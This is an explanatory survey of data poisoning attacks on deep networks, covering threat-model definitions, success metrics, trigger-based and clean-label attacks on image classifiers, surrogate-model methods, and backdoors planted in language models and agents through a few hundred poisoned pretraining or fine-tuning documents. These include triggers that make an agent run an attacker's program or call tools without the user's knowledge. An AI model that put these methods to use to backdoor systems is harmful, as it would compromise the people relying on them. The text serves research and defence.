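# Black-box poisoning of deep networks: how it is done, why trigger patterns are easy to spot, and how to judge the experiments

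## What black-box poisoning means and how its success is measured

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes errors that serve the attacker. The first known case was in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Deep networks made the problem worse because they need more data than anyone can inspect by hand. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 28 organizations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

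The victim model is the network that the attacker wants to corrupt. In the broad sense, black-box poisoning means altering that model's training data without access to its weights or gradients. Many papers use the term more narrowly or differently, so anyone judging a claim has to find out which sense applies.

### Training, gradients and why an attacker wants them

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A deep network computes those scores in layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. In doing so, it represents each image as a vector of internal activations, and the space of these vectors is its feature space. Training starts from random weights or, in fine-tuning, from already trained weights. The training program runs labeled images through the network, computes a loss, which is a number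 that is large when the scores disagree with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The gradient gives the direction of the adjustment. It has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 raises the loss from 0.70 to 0.72. The entry for that weight is about 2, so the program lowers the weight a little. It adjusts all the weights at once in this way, one batch at a time, over many passes through the data.

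The same calculation works on pixels. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and one backward pass through the network yields the slope of the loss for every one of them. Someone who holds the network can therefore compute which small change to an image moves the output most. Poisoning adds a complication, since the attacker changes a training image but cares about a prediction that the network will make later, after it has trained on that image. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, set this out as a problem on two levels, which in simplified notation reads:

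minimize over P: L(t, b; ŵ(P)), where ŵ(P) = argmin over w of L(P ∪ C; w)

The attacker wants the network to misclassify an image t as class b. On the inner level, the victim trains the weights w on the poisoned images P and the clean images C, which yields the trained weights ŵ(P). On the outer level, the attacker looks for the P that makes a network with those weights classify t as b.

Without gradients, the simplest way to compare two candidate sets of poison is to train a network on each, which is far too slow when each image has thousands of adjustable values. Gradients make the search faster. One method that Goldblum and colleagues describe simulates several training steps and carries the gradient back through them to the poisoned image. It takes so much memory that its inventors crafted one image at a time. A less demanding method from 2020, Witches' Brew, compares two gradients instead.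 Let g be the gradient of the training loss on the poison, and h the gradient of the attacker's loss, which falls as t moves toward b. A training step of size η on the poison changes the weights by −ηg, and to a first approximation that changes the attacker's loss by −η(g·h). If the attacker adjusts the pixels until g and h point the same way, the product is positive and the victim's ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss.

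Computing g and h requires a network. A black-box attacker can either compute them on a surrogate model, a network it trains or downloads to stand in for the victim, or use a form of poison that needs no gradients.

### Triggers, targets and labels

A backdoor is a learned behavior that a particular pattern, the trigger, switches on. In the best-known early demonstration, BadNets (2017), a classifier labeled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a small yellow sticker, and classified signs without the sticker normally. Triggerless poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular, unmodified input. *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app but cannot edit the app to add a trigger. A third aim, reducing overall accuracy, has a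 longer history in spam filtering, but NIST points out that the damage usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures.

Poisoning is easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at test time so that an already trained model misreads them. Adversarial examples leave the training data and weights unchanged, whereas in a backdoor attack the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and must later get it into the input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In return, the attacker gets a trigger that works on almost any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data. Goldblum and colleagues note that adversarial changes that transfer this widely are less effective. An assessment should consider access at test time separately. In *FRAME*, a method for rating such risks,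 Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) ask about this access for a specific actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, because the answer depends on the actor.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker assigns wrong labels, for example by adding a trigger to a photograph of a truck and labeling it "bird". In clean-label poisoning, the labels still fit the images. The clean-label setting suits attackers who can submit data but not label it. Malware detection is the standard example, since anyone can upload a file but antivirus software or an engineer decides whether to label it malicious. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

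Whether an altered image still fits its label depends on how much the attacker changed it, so papers state a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A common bound is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Attacks described as "clean-label" can still change images visibly. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that one such attack made a cat unrecognizable, and that another, with a bound of 25.5, produced a visibly noisy airplane.

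### The measures, worked through on CIFAR-10

Much of the poisoning literature uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs that Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton assembled. Its ten classes include bird, cat and truck. The training set has 50,000 images (5,000 per class), and the test set has 10,000 (1,000 per class).

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In a training set of 50,000 images, a rate of 0.3% means 150 altered images. For example, the attacker might take 150 photographs of things other than birds, put a small square in the corner of each and relabel them "bird". The victim then trains on all 50,000 images.

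The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. To measure it, the experimenter adds the same square to the 9,000 test images that do not show birds. If the poisoned model calls 8,100 of them birds, the attack success rate is 90%. Including the 1,000 real bird images would inflate the rate, because even an unpoisoned model that ignores the square and recognizes 950 of them would score at least 9.5% on the full test set. Published definitions do not always state this exclusion. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of backdoor defenses, divides the number of backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs without specifying which inputs those are, so readers need to check the experimental details for the exclusion.

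Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the square, that the poisoned model classifies correctly. If it gets 9,400 of 10,000 right, its clean accuracy is 94%. This should be compared with the accuracy of the same network trained on unpoisoned data. If the unpoisoned network scores 95%, the attack has lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Suciu and colleagues prefer to express this as a performance ratio, here 94/95, or about 0.99. Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together, because a broken network that labels every image "bird" has an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%.

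Each triggerless poisoning attack has a single target and either succeeds or fails, so the success rate is the share of repeated attacks that succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per setting. For each trial, they picked one of ten trained copies of the network and randomly chose the target image, the class to poison and the images to alter. One attack succeeded in 92 trials, which they report as 92.00 ± 2.71%. The margin matches one standard error for 100 yes-or-no trials, so a gap of three or four points between two attacks tested this way could easily be due to chance.

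They also object to comparing papers by poisoning rate, because they found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the rate is fixed. For example, 150 images are 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set but 0.15% of Tiny-ImageNet's, which is twice as large. If a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 alters only birds, those 150 images are also 3% of the bird class. A claim is much easier to judge when the paper reports the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset along with the rate.

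### What "black-box" leaves open

When a victim trains a network from scratch, the weights do not exist yet when the attacker makes the poison, so the attacker cannot have access to them. The white-box attacker in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) instead knows the clean data, the architecture, the training scheme and the target image, and can use them to simulate the victim's training closely. Victims who fine-tune often start from a public pre-trained network and sometimes leave most of it unchanged. An attacker who downloads the same network then has part of the victim's model, so a "black-box" attacker in this setting may know much more about the victim than the term implies.

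More commonly the attacker has a surrogate model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides black-box attacks into transfer attacks, which compute the poison on a surrogate in the hope that it also works on the victim model, and query attacks, which refine the poison using the victim model's outputs. It notes that transfer attacks are called "black-box" even though the attacker knows something about the training data or the model. NIST classes poisoning by transfer as gray-box, its category between white-box and black-box, and gives label flipping, where the attacker only supplies wrong labels, as a simple black-box strategy. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* calls attacks with a surrogate "partially black-box" and says that their performance drops severely, but it relies on an earlier benchmark for this and doesn't test it.

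An attacker can also work without any gradients. The attacker needs no network to design a fixed square with a wrong label, so Goldblum and colleagues class such triggers as usable in the black-box setting.

Definitions also differ on queries. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, describe a black-box attacker who typically queries the model and observes its predictions. Queries help a poisoner less directly than they help someone making adversarial examples, who can try an altered input and see at once whether it works. The poisoner is querying a model that has already been trained, so can act on the answers only if the victim trains again. A threat model that allows queries should therefore specify how many are allowed, what they return and whether the victim retrains afterwards.

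Papers also differ in how much access to the training data they give the attacker. Zhao and colleagues give their black-box attacker none. Goldblum and colleagues observed in 2020 that the triggerless attacks of the time implicitly assumed knowledge of the whole dataset. Other attackers fall between these extremes, holding part of the data or similar data that they collected themselves. Suciu and colleagues complained in 2018 that "black-box" attackers had inconsistent powers across papers, with one knowing every feature the victim used and another having only the raw data. They proposed describing an attacker by the features it knows, the learning algorithm it knows, the training instances it holds and the features it can modify.

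Two recent papers use "black-box" for attackers with very different access. Abad and colleagues (November 2025) use it for an attacker with only indirect influence, who might submit inputs through a public interface or put stickers on real stop signs in the hope that somebody photographs them for a training set. They call an attacker gray-box if it can inject samples into part of the training data but controls neither the model nor the training. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on choosing which images to poison, applies the term "black-box" to an attacker that sees the entire clean training set, replaces images of its choice with triggered copies and sets their labels. This attacker may use a public pre-trained network to pick the images, but it does not know the victim's architecture, weights, optimizer, initialization or training procedure.

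This attacker is gray-box under the 2025 scheme. Because it knows the training data, it also falls outside Zhao and colleagues' definition of black-box. Yang and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and not knowing the victim's architecture does put the attacker at a disadvantage. But a reader who saw only the word "black-box" might imagine a stranger uploading a few photographs, when the attacker in the experiments can read and edit a finished dataset.

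### How outsiders reach a training set

Most attack papers assume that the attacker can change the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do so with datasets collected from the web. Many large image datasets at the time were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. The content at an address could change after the maintainers compiled the list, and some addresses belonged to expired domains that were for sale. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They also showed that short-lived edits to crowd-edited sites such as Wikipedia could survive in the snapshots that people train on.

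One hundredth of a percent is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, but would be only 5 in CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could gain access to the data, but they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. The $60 figure dates from before they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied. After the warning, the maintainers of six datasets adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which compare each downloaded file with a stored fingerprint.

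Their attacker could not edit the captions, but it could replace an image with one that no longer matched its caption. Labels may therefore not fit the images even when the attacker cannot change the labels. The following questions show how this attacker's powers differ from those of Yang and colleagues' attacker.

| Question to put to the threat model | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 experiments | Carlini and colleagues, datasets of web addresses |
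|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker know about the victim model? | Nothing about its architecture, weights or training | Not specified; the work concerns access to data |
| Does it query the victim model? | No queries in the threat model | No queries in the threat model |
| How much of the training data does it see? | All of the clean set | The published list of addresses and captions |
| What may it alter? | Up to 20 of 50,000 images | The content at a small share of the addresses; it cannot add or remove entries |
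| Does it set the labels? | Yes | No |
| Does it control training? | No | No |
| Must it also alter inputs at test time? | Yes, to insert the trigger | Depends on the attack it mounts |

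## Poisoning with a fixed pattern and no optimization

In the simplest black-box attack, the attacker pastes a fixed pattern onto some images and gives them the target label, as in the example of the 150 CIFAR-10 photographs with a square and the label "bird". The victim's network then learns to associate the pattern with that label during ordinary training.

### Why training does the rest

A truck with a square still looks like a truck, so early in training the network gives "bird" a low probability and the loss on that image is high. The network could memorize all 150 images, but every image with the square is labeled "bird", so a simpler way to lower the loss on all of them is to raise the bird score whenever the square is present. This doesn't raise the loss on the clean images, because none of them has a square.

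A stripped-down classifier makes this more precise. Let the bird score be

s = a + v·z

where a depends on the rest of the image, and z is 1 if the square is present and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. For an image labeled "bird", the gradient of that loss with respect to the weight v is −(1 − p)·z. If p is 0.01 for a truck with a square, the gradient is −0.99, and the training step raises v. For a clean image z is 0, so the gradient is 0 and the image has no effect on v, whatever its label. The increases from the poisoned images add up until the square alone is enough to produce the answer "bird". In a real network, many weights detect the square together and clean images use some of the same weights, so clean training can wear a backdoor down.

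### Digits, traffic signs and faces

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tried the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one set of experiments, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images in any of these networks, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. Some filters in the first layer had become detectors for the trigger, much like the weight v above. The attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, which is a lot by the standards of later work.

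They then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The poisoned detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. Average clean accuracy changed little, from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%. But when the detector was poisoned with the bomb sticker, its accuracy on speed limit signs without stickers fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note also fooled the detector, though they tested only one photograph.

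The attacker in these experiments is a company that trains the network for a customer and can change anything about the training, so the attack is not black-box. For some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the batch size to make the training error converge, which an outsider who only supplies data cannot do.

Later that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, removed this advantage. Their attacker knows neither the victim's architecture nor any of its training images, and can only add a few labeled images. They trained the victim, a face recognition network, on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attacker wants the network to identify other people as one chosen person.

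Some of their triggers cover the whole image. If k is the pattern and x the photograph, the blended image is αk + (1 − α)x, computed pixel by pixel. The attacker can use a small α in the training data, where somebody might notice the pattern, and a larger one at test time. Other triggers are glasses pasted onto the face, either opaque or blended in the same way.

| Trigger | Strength in the poisoned images | Strength at test time | Number of poisoned images | Attack success rate |
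|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular face photograph, with slight noise | Full | Full | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | Opaque | Opaque | 57 | About 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 20% blend | Opaque | 57 | 7% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium size | 20% blend | Opaque | 115 | 22% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image | 2% blend | 20% blend | 115 | 83% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 20% blend | 50% blend | 115 | 97% |

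The five-image attack is much narrower than the others because its backdoor works only on near-copies of a single photograph. Among the glasses, medium purple sunglasses at a 20% blend needed 57 images to exceed a 90% success rate, while the black frames needed about ten times as many. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the sunglasses cover more of the face. The number of images needed also depended on how the victim trained the network. When they retrained only the last layer of a public face network, 11 images with the noise pattern gave a success rate of 99.9%, but the cartoon needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%.

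The 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of the dataset. However, the dataset averages roughly 470 images per person, so they would be about a fifth of the images labeled as the target person. An auditor who looks through one label at a time is much more likely to notice them than the overall rate suggests.

Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses on five volunteers. The poison for each test included 20 photographs of the other four volunteers wearing the glasses, along with digitally edited images. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked on every test photograph of two of the volunteers. For the other three, the success rate was still below 100% with 200 poisoned images. Each volunteer had only five test photographs per pair of glasses, so a single photograph changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. These tests show that a physical trigger can work, but they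 are too small to measure how reliably it works.

### Choosing which images to poison

These early attackers picked the images to poison at random. Random selection is already effective on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 randomly chosen images, 0.04% of the training set, a small patch had a success rate of 81.2%. Their method raised this to 98.3% with the same number of images, averaged over five runs, and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 94%.

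The method chooses the 20 images to represent the variety of the dataset. The attacker uses an unmodified public pre-trained network to convert every image outside the target class into a feature vector. K-means clustering then divides the vectors into 20 groups, one for each image the attacker may poison, and the attacker poisons the image closest to the center of each group. A random choice might include several similar photographs of white trucks, which would add little to each other, and no frogs.

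Choosing the images this way took 21 seconds. An older method, which trains a surrogate classifier and records which images it repeatedly forgets, took almost an hour and reached a success rate of 86.1%. To check whether the gain came only from a better mix of classes, Yang and colleagues drew random images in the same class proportions as their own selection. The success rate was about 11 percentage points lower, so the choice within each class also matters. The success rate varied somewhat with the victim. It was 89.7% on a transformer, a different kind of network, and between 86.3% and 91.8% when the victim used Adam, another common training algorithm.

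Clean-label attacks are harder because the gradient, −(1 − p)·z, shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. If the attacker puts the square on a real bird that the network already recognizes with a probability of 0.95, the gradient is only −0.05·z, a twentieth of what a mislabeled truck would give. The network can already predict the label from the bird's own features, so it learns little from the square.

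*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by poisoning images that are unusual for their class. The attacker supplies the images for one class, sees no others, and knows nothing about the victim model. It uses a public pre-trained network to measure how far each image lies, in feature space, from its 50 nearest neighbors in the class, then adds the trigger to the images with the largest average distance. An image of a bird that hardly looks like a bird has a low p, so the square becomes useful again.

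On CIFAR-10, poisoning 250 random images of the target class (0.5% of the training set) gave a success rate of 31% with a small patch. Choosing the 250 oddest images instead raised it to between 86% and 90%, depending on the pre-trained network. On a dataset of German traffic signs, with 5% of the target class poisoned, choosing the oddest images raised the patch's success rate only from 6% to at most 10%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the signs to test the method on data that differ strongly from the ordinary photographs used to train the pre-trained networks. Two other triggers did better on the signs but never exceeded 60%. The gain on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show how well the method works on other data.

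Yang and colleagues choose the most typical image of each group, while Nguyen and colleagues choose the least typical images of a class. The labels probably explain this apparent conflict. An image with a wrong label is hard to learn however typical it is, so the attacker only has to avoid redundant images. When the labels are correct, the attacker first has to find images that are hard to learn.

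### Changing only the labels

Companies often pay outside annotators to label their data, and a dishonest annotator can change the labels but not the images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a two-phase attack of this kind. Before training, the attacker changes some labels. At test time, the attacker either slightly alters an input so that it contains the trigger or submits an image that already activates the backdoor.

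The trigger therefore has to be something that some of the training images already contain, such as a certain background color. Some test images will contain it too, so the attack tends to lower clean accuracy. Suppose that 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images without birds have the chosen background, and the attacker relabels all 2,250 of them as birds. About 5% of the 9,000 test images without birds, or 450, will also have that background. If the victim model learns the rule perfectly, it will classify all 450 as birds, and clean accuracy will fall by up to 4.5 percentage points. A pasted square does not lower accuracy in this way, because ordinary images do not contain it.

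The real loss depends on exactly what the model learns and may differ from this estimate, but measured losses for earlier methods were large. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reaching a success rate above 50% with these methods often lowered clean accuracy, averaged over six datasets, by more than 8 points. Anyone who knows what accuracy to expect would notice such a drop.

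Xu and colleagues reduced the loss by searching for a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. Their attacker uses optimization, but only to find the feature and the images that have it. The attacker trains a generator that takes an image, its class and a switch set to 0 or 1, and produces an altered version of the image. A second network checks whether the altered images look like real training images. A third, the recognizer, learns to predict the switch's setting from the altered image, and the generator learns to make this prediction easy. All three networks receive the class, which encourages the generator to vary something other than the class.

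After this preparation, the attacker runs the recognizer on the real training images and relabels those that look most like "switch 1". At test time, the generator adds the same feature to any input. Relabeling 0.5% of the images outside the target class (225 images on CIFAR-10) lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The paper gives the success rate for this setting as 97.9% in one place and 100% in another, a discrepancy a reviewer should ask about. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 92.1%, and it fell to 45.9% when the attacker relabeled only 0.1%.

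In these tests the generator always received the true class of the input. The attacker also has to pass each input through the generator, which is harder than putting a sticker on a sign.

### A few hundred documents in a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, most of it from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens for a model that trains on 260 billion, and still more for larger models.

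Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

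The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and it was meant to make the model produce gibberish, a harmless behavior. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary openings with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is high for gibberish. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

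With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, which hardly changed the result.

The pattern also held for other behaviors. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.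 When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

But the number depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For the same task and 1,000 examples, it ranged from 20 to 90.

Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow set of behaviors and that more complex ones might need more data. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Their small experiments suggest that some would not. After fine-tuning on at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German less than 30% of the time. A similar treatment brought the rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter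 model.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addresses both limits. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on entirely clean data to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker. In the most effective design, the poisoned documents stated this behavior in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about the software, rather than showing it in sample conversations.

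With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model issued the command for 10.5% of prompts. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command, so these figures are higher than the success rate for a single attempt.

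Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, with the rare string as trigger. The agent then issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even though the dose was ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and the two studies differ in both the behavior and the measure of success, so the comparison does not show which factor made the attack harder. It does show that 250 documents cannot be assumed to be enough for every backdoor in every model. Whether the required number stays constant for this harder behavior is still open, because all of the models trained on the same amount of text.

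### Why the count can matter more than the percentage

The stripped-down classifier suggests an explanation. Suppose the victim trains on batches of 100 images, so that one pass through the data takes 500 steps with 50,000 images and 1,000 steps with 100,000. Each of the 150 poisoned images still comes up once per pass and raises v by the same amount, while the clean images do not change v. Doubling the clean data therefore halves the percentage of poisoned images but does not change the total increase in v.

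This holds only if the victim makes the same number of passes through the larger dataset. If the number of training steps is fixed, doubling the data halves the number of times the model trains on each poisoned image, and the poisoned percentage matters again. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained for longer on larger datasets, so every model went through all of its poisoned documents. They also found that putting more poisoned examples in each batch made each one less effective, and they hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

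If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage, a growing dataset helps the attacker, who has more places to insert the same number. The percentage still matters to a defender who inspects data at random. Someone who checks 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 20 poisoned ones, and that chance rises as the dataset grows.

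Two papers from late 2026 support the emphasis on the number of poisoned examples but show that clean data also matters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which is a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Clean examples also kept the backdoor tied to its trigger, and when there were too few relative to the poison, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

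In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean data even made the attack stronger. The backdoor made a model with 8 billion parameters answer in German when triggered by the user name Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but training on the same 5,000 plus clean examples produced some. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. The stripped-down classifier does not predict this, because clean examples have no effect on its trigger weight. An experimenter who tests poisoned examples without clean data could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

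## Poisoning through a surrogate model or by querying the victim

A pasted square works without gradients, but anyone who looks through the images may spot the square or the wrong label. An attacker who wants correct labels and barely visible changes usually has to compute those changes pixel by pixel. This is the two-level problem again: the attacker chooses the data, and the victim trains on them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write it for triggerless poisoning roughly as follows:

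minimize over Δ: L(F(t; ŵ(Δ)), b), where ŵ(Δ) = argmin over w of (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here F(x; w) is the output of a network with weights w for the image x, t is the target image, and b is the class the attacker wants for it. The N training images xᵢ have labels yᵢ, and Δᵢ is the change to xᵢ. It is zero for every image the attacker does not control, and none of its entries may exceed the perturbation bound. For a backdoor, the attacker replaces t with a batch of images that carry the trigger.

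### Why the exact gradient is out of reach

To solve this by gradient descent on the pixels, the attacker needs the slope of its loss with respect to each pixel of the poison. By the chain rule, that slope is

h · dŵ/dΔ

where h is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights, and dŵ/dΔ is the shift in the trained weights when the pixel changes.

In a very simple model, the attacker can calculate this shift without training anything. Suppose the model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of 100 numbers, one of which, p, comes from the attacker. If the other 99 add up to zero, the trained weight is p/100, so raising p by 1 raises the weight by 0.01.

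A deep network has no such formula. Training reaches ŵ through a long series of steps, wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηg(wₖ, Δ), and the effect of a pixel builds up along the way:

dwₖ₊₁/dΔ = (I − ηHₖ) · dwₖ/dΔ − η · ∂g/∂Δ

The last term is the pixel's direct effect on the current step. The term before it carries forward the effect of all earlier steps, modified by Hₖ, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100,000 steps, and an exact calculation would have to include all of them.

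An outsider cannot do this calculation, because it depends on the victim's architecture, starting weights, order of batches and clean images. Geiping and colleagues consider it intractable for deep networks even when the attacker knows all of this. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, shortened the calculation by following only two training steps at a time. It averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages, so that the poison would work throughout training. Geiping and colleagues calculate that this still took about as much computation as 8,900 passes through the training data.

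Most later attacks use a fixed surrogate model instead of following the training. They give the poison some property in the surrogate that makes the chosen error likely in the victim model too.

### Surrounding the target in feature space

The easiest victims are those who download a pre-trained network, freeze it and train only a new last layer. The frozen part maps an image x to a feature vector φ(x), and poison in the new training data cannot change this mapping. The last layer is a linear classifier on these vectors.

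Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked such victims with feature collision. To make a fish pass for a dog, the attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, a, and looks for the image

p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − a‖²

The first term pulls the image toward the target fish in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the original dog, so a human labeler calls it a dog. When the victim trains the last layer to classify the poisoned image as a dog, the boundary between the classes moves, and the target fish usually ends up on the dog side too.

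The attacker has to know the weights of φ but needs none of the victim's training data. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a frozen InceptionV3 network with 1,801 training images of dogs and fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test images, and the attack succeeded every time with a single poisoned image. It did so partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison.

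The attack was much weaker when the victim retrained all the layers. In a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned image's features again resembled those of ordinary images in its class, while the target's features stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues then mixed a faint copy of the target into each of about 50 poisoned images, which raised the success rate to at most 60%.

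A black-box attacker does not have access to φ, the victim model's feature extractor. The attacker can make the poison and target images have similar features in several surrogate models, but the images may still be far apart in the victim's feature space. Using many surrogates also constrains the poison so tightly that the target starts to show in it. In one example from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the outline of a fish appeared in photographs of hooks.

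Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope attack loosens the constraints by surrounding the target with several poisoned images. It relies on a property of linear classifiers. Let s(φ) = u·φ + v be the amount by which the score for "ship" exceeds the score for "frog". If the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisoned ones, φ(t) = Σ cⱼφ(pⱼ), with weights cⱼ that are at least zero and add up to 1, then

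s(φ(t)) = Σ cⱼ s(φ(pⱼ))

If the victim's classifier labels all the poisoned images "ship", every term on the right is at least zero and the sum is positive, so the target gets a higher score for "ship" too. The same holds for every other class. The attacker therefore minimizes the distance between φ(t) and such an average, summed over all the surrogates, and the weights may differ between surrogates. No single poisoned image has to be close to the target, which leaves more room for error when the victim model's feature space differs from the surrogates'.

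Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogate models with six architectures to craft five poisoned ship images that would make a victim model classify one frog image as a ship. They repeated this for 50 frog images. The victims fine-tuned on 500 images, so the five poisons made up 1% of the data and a tenth of the ships. Six of the eight victim models shared an architecture with the surrogates, while ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did not. When the victims trained only the last layer, feature collision's success rate never exceeded 50%, while the polytope attack's reached or came close to 50% in most cases.

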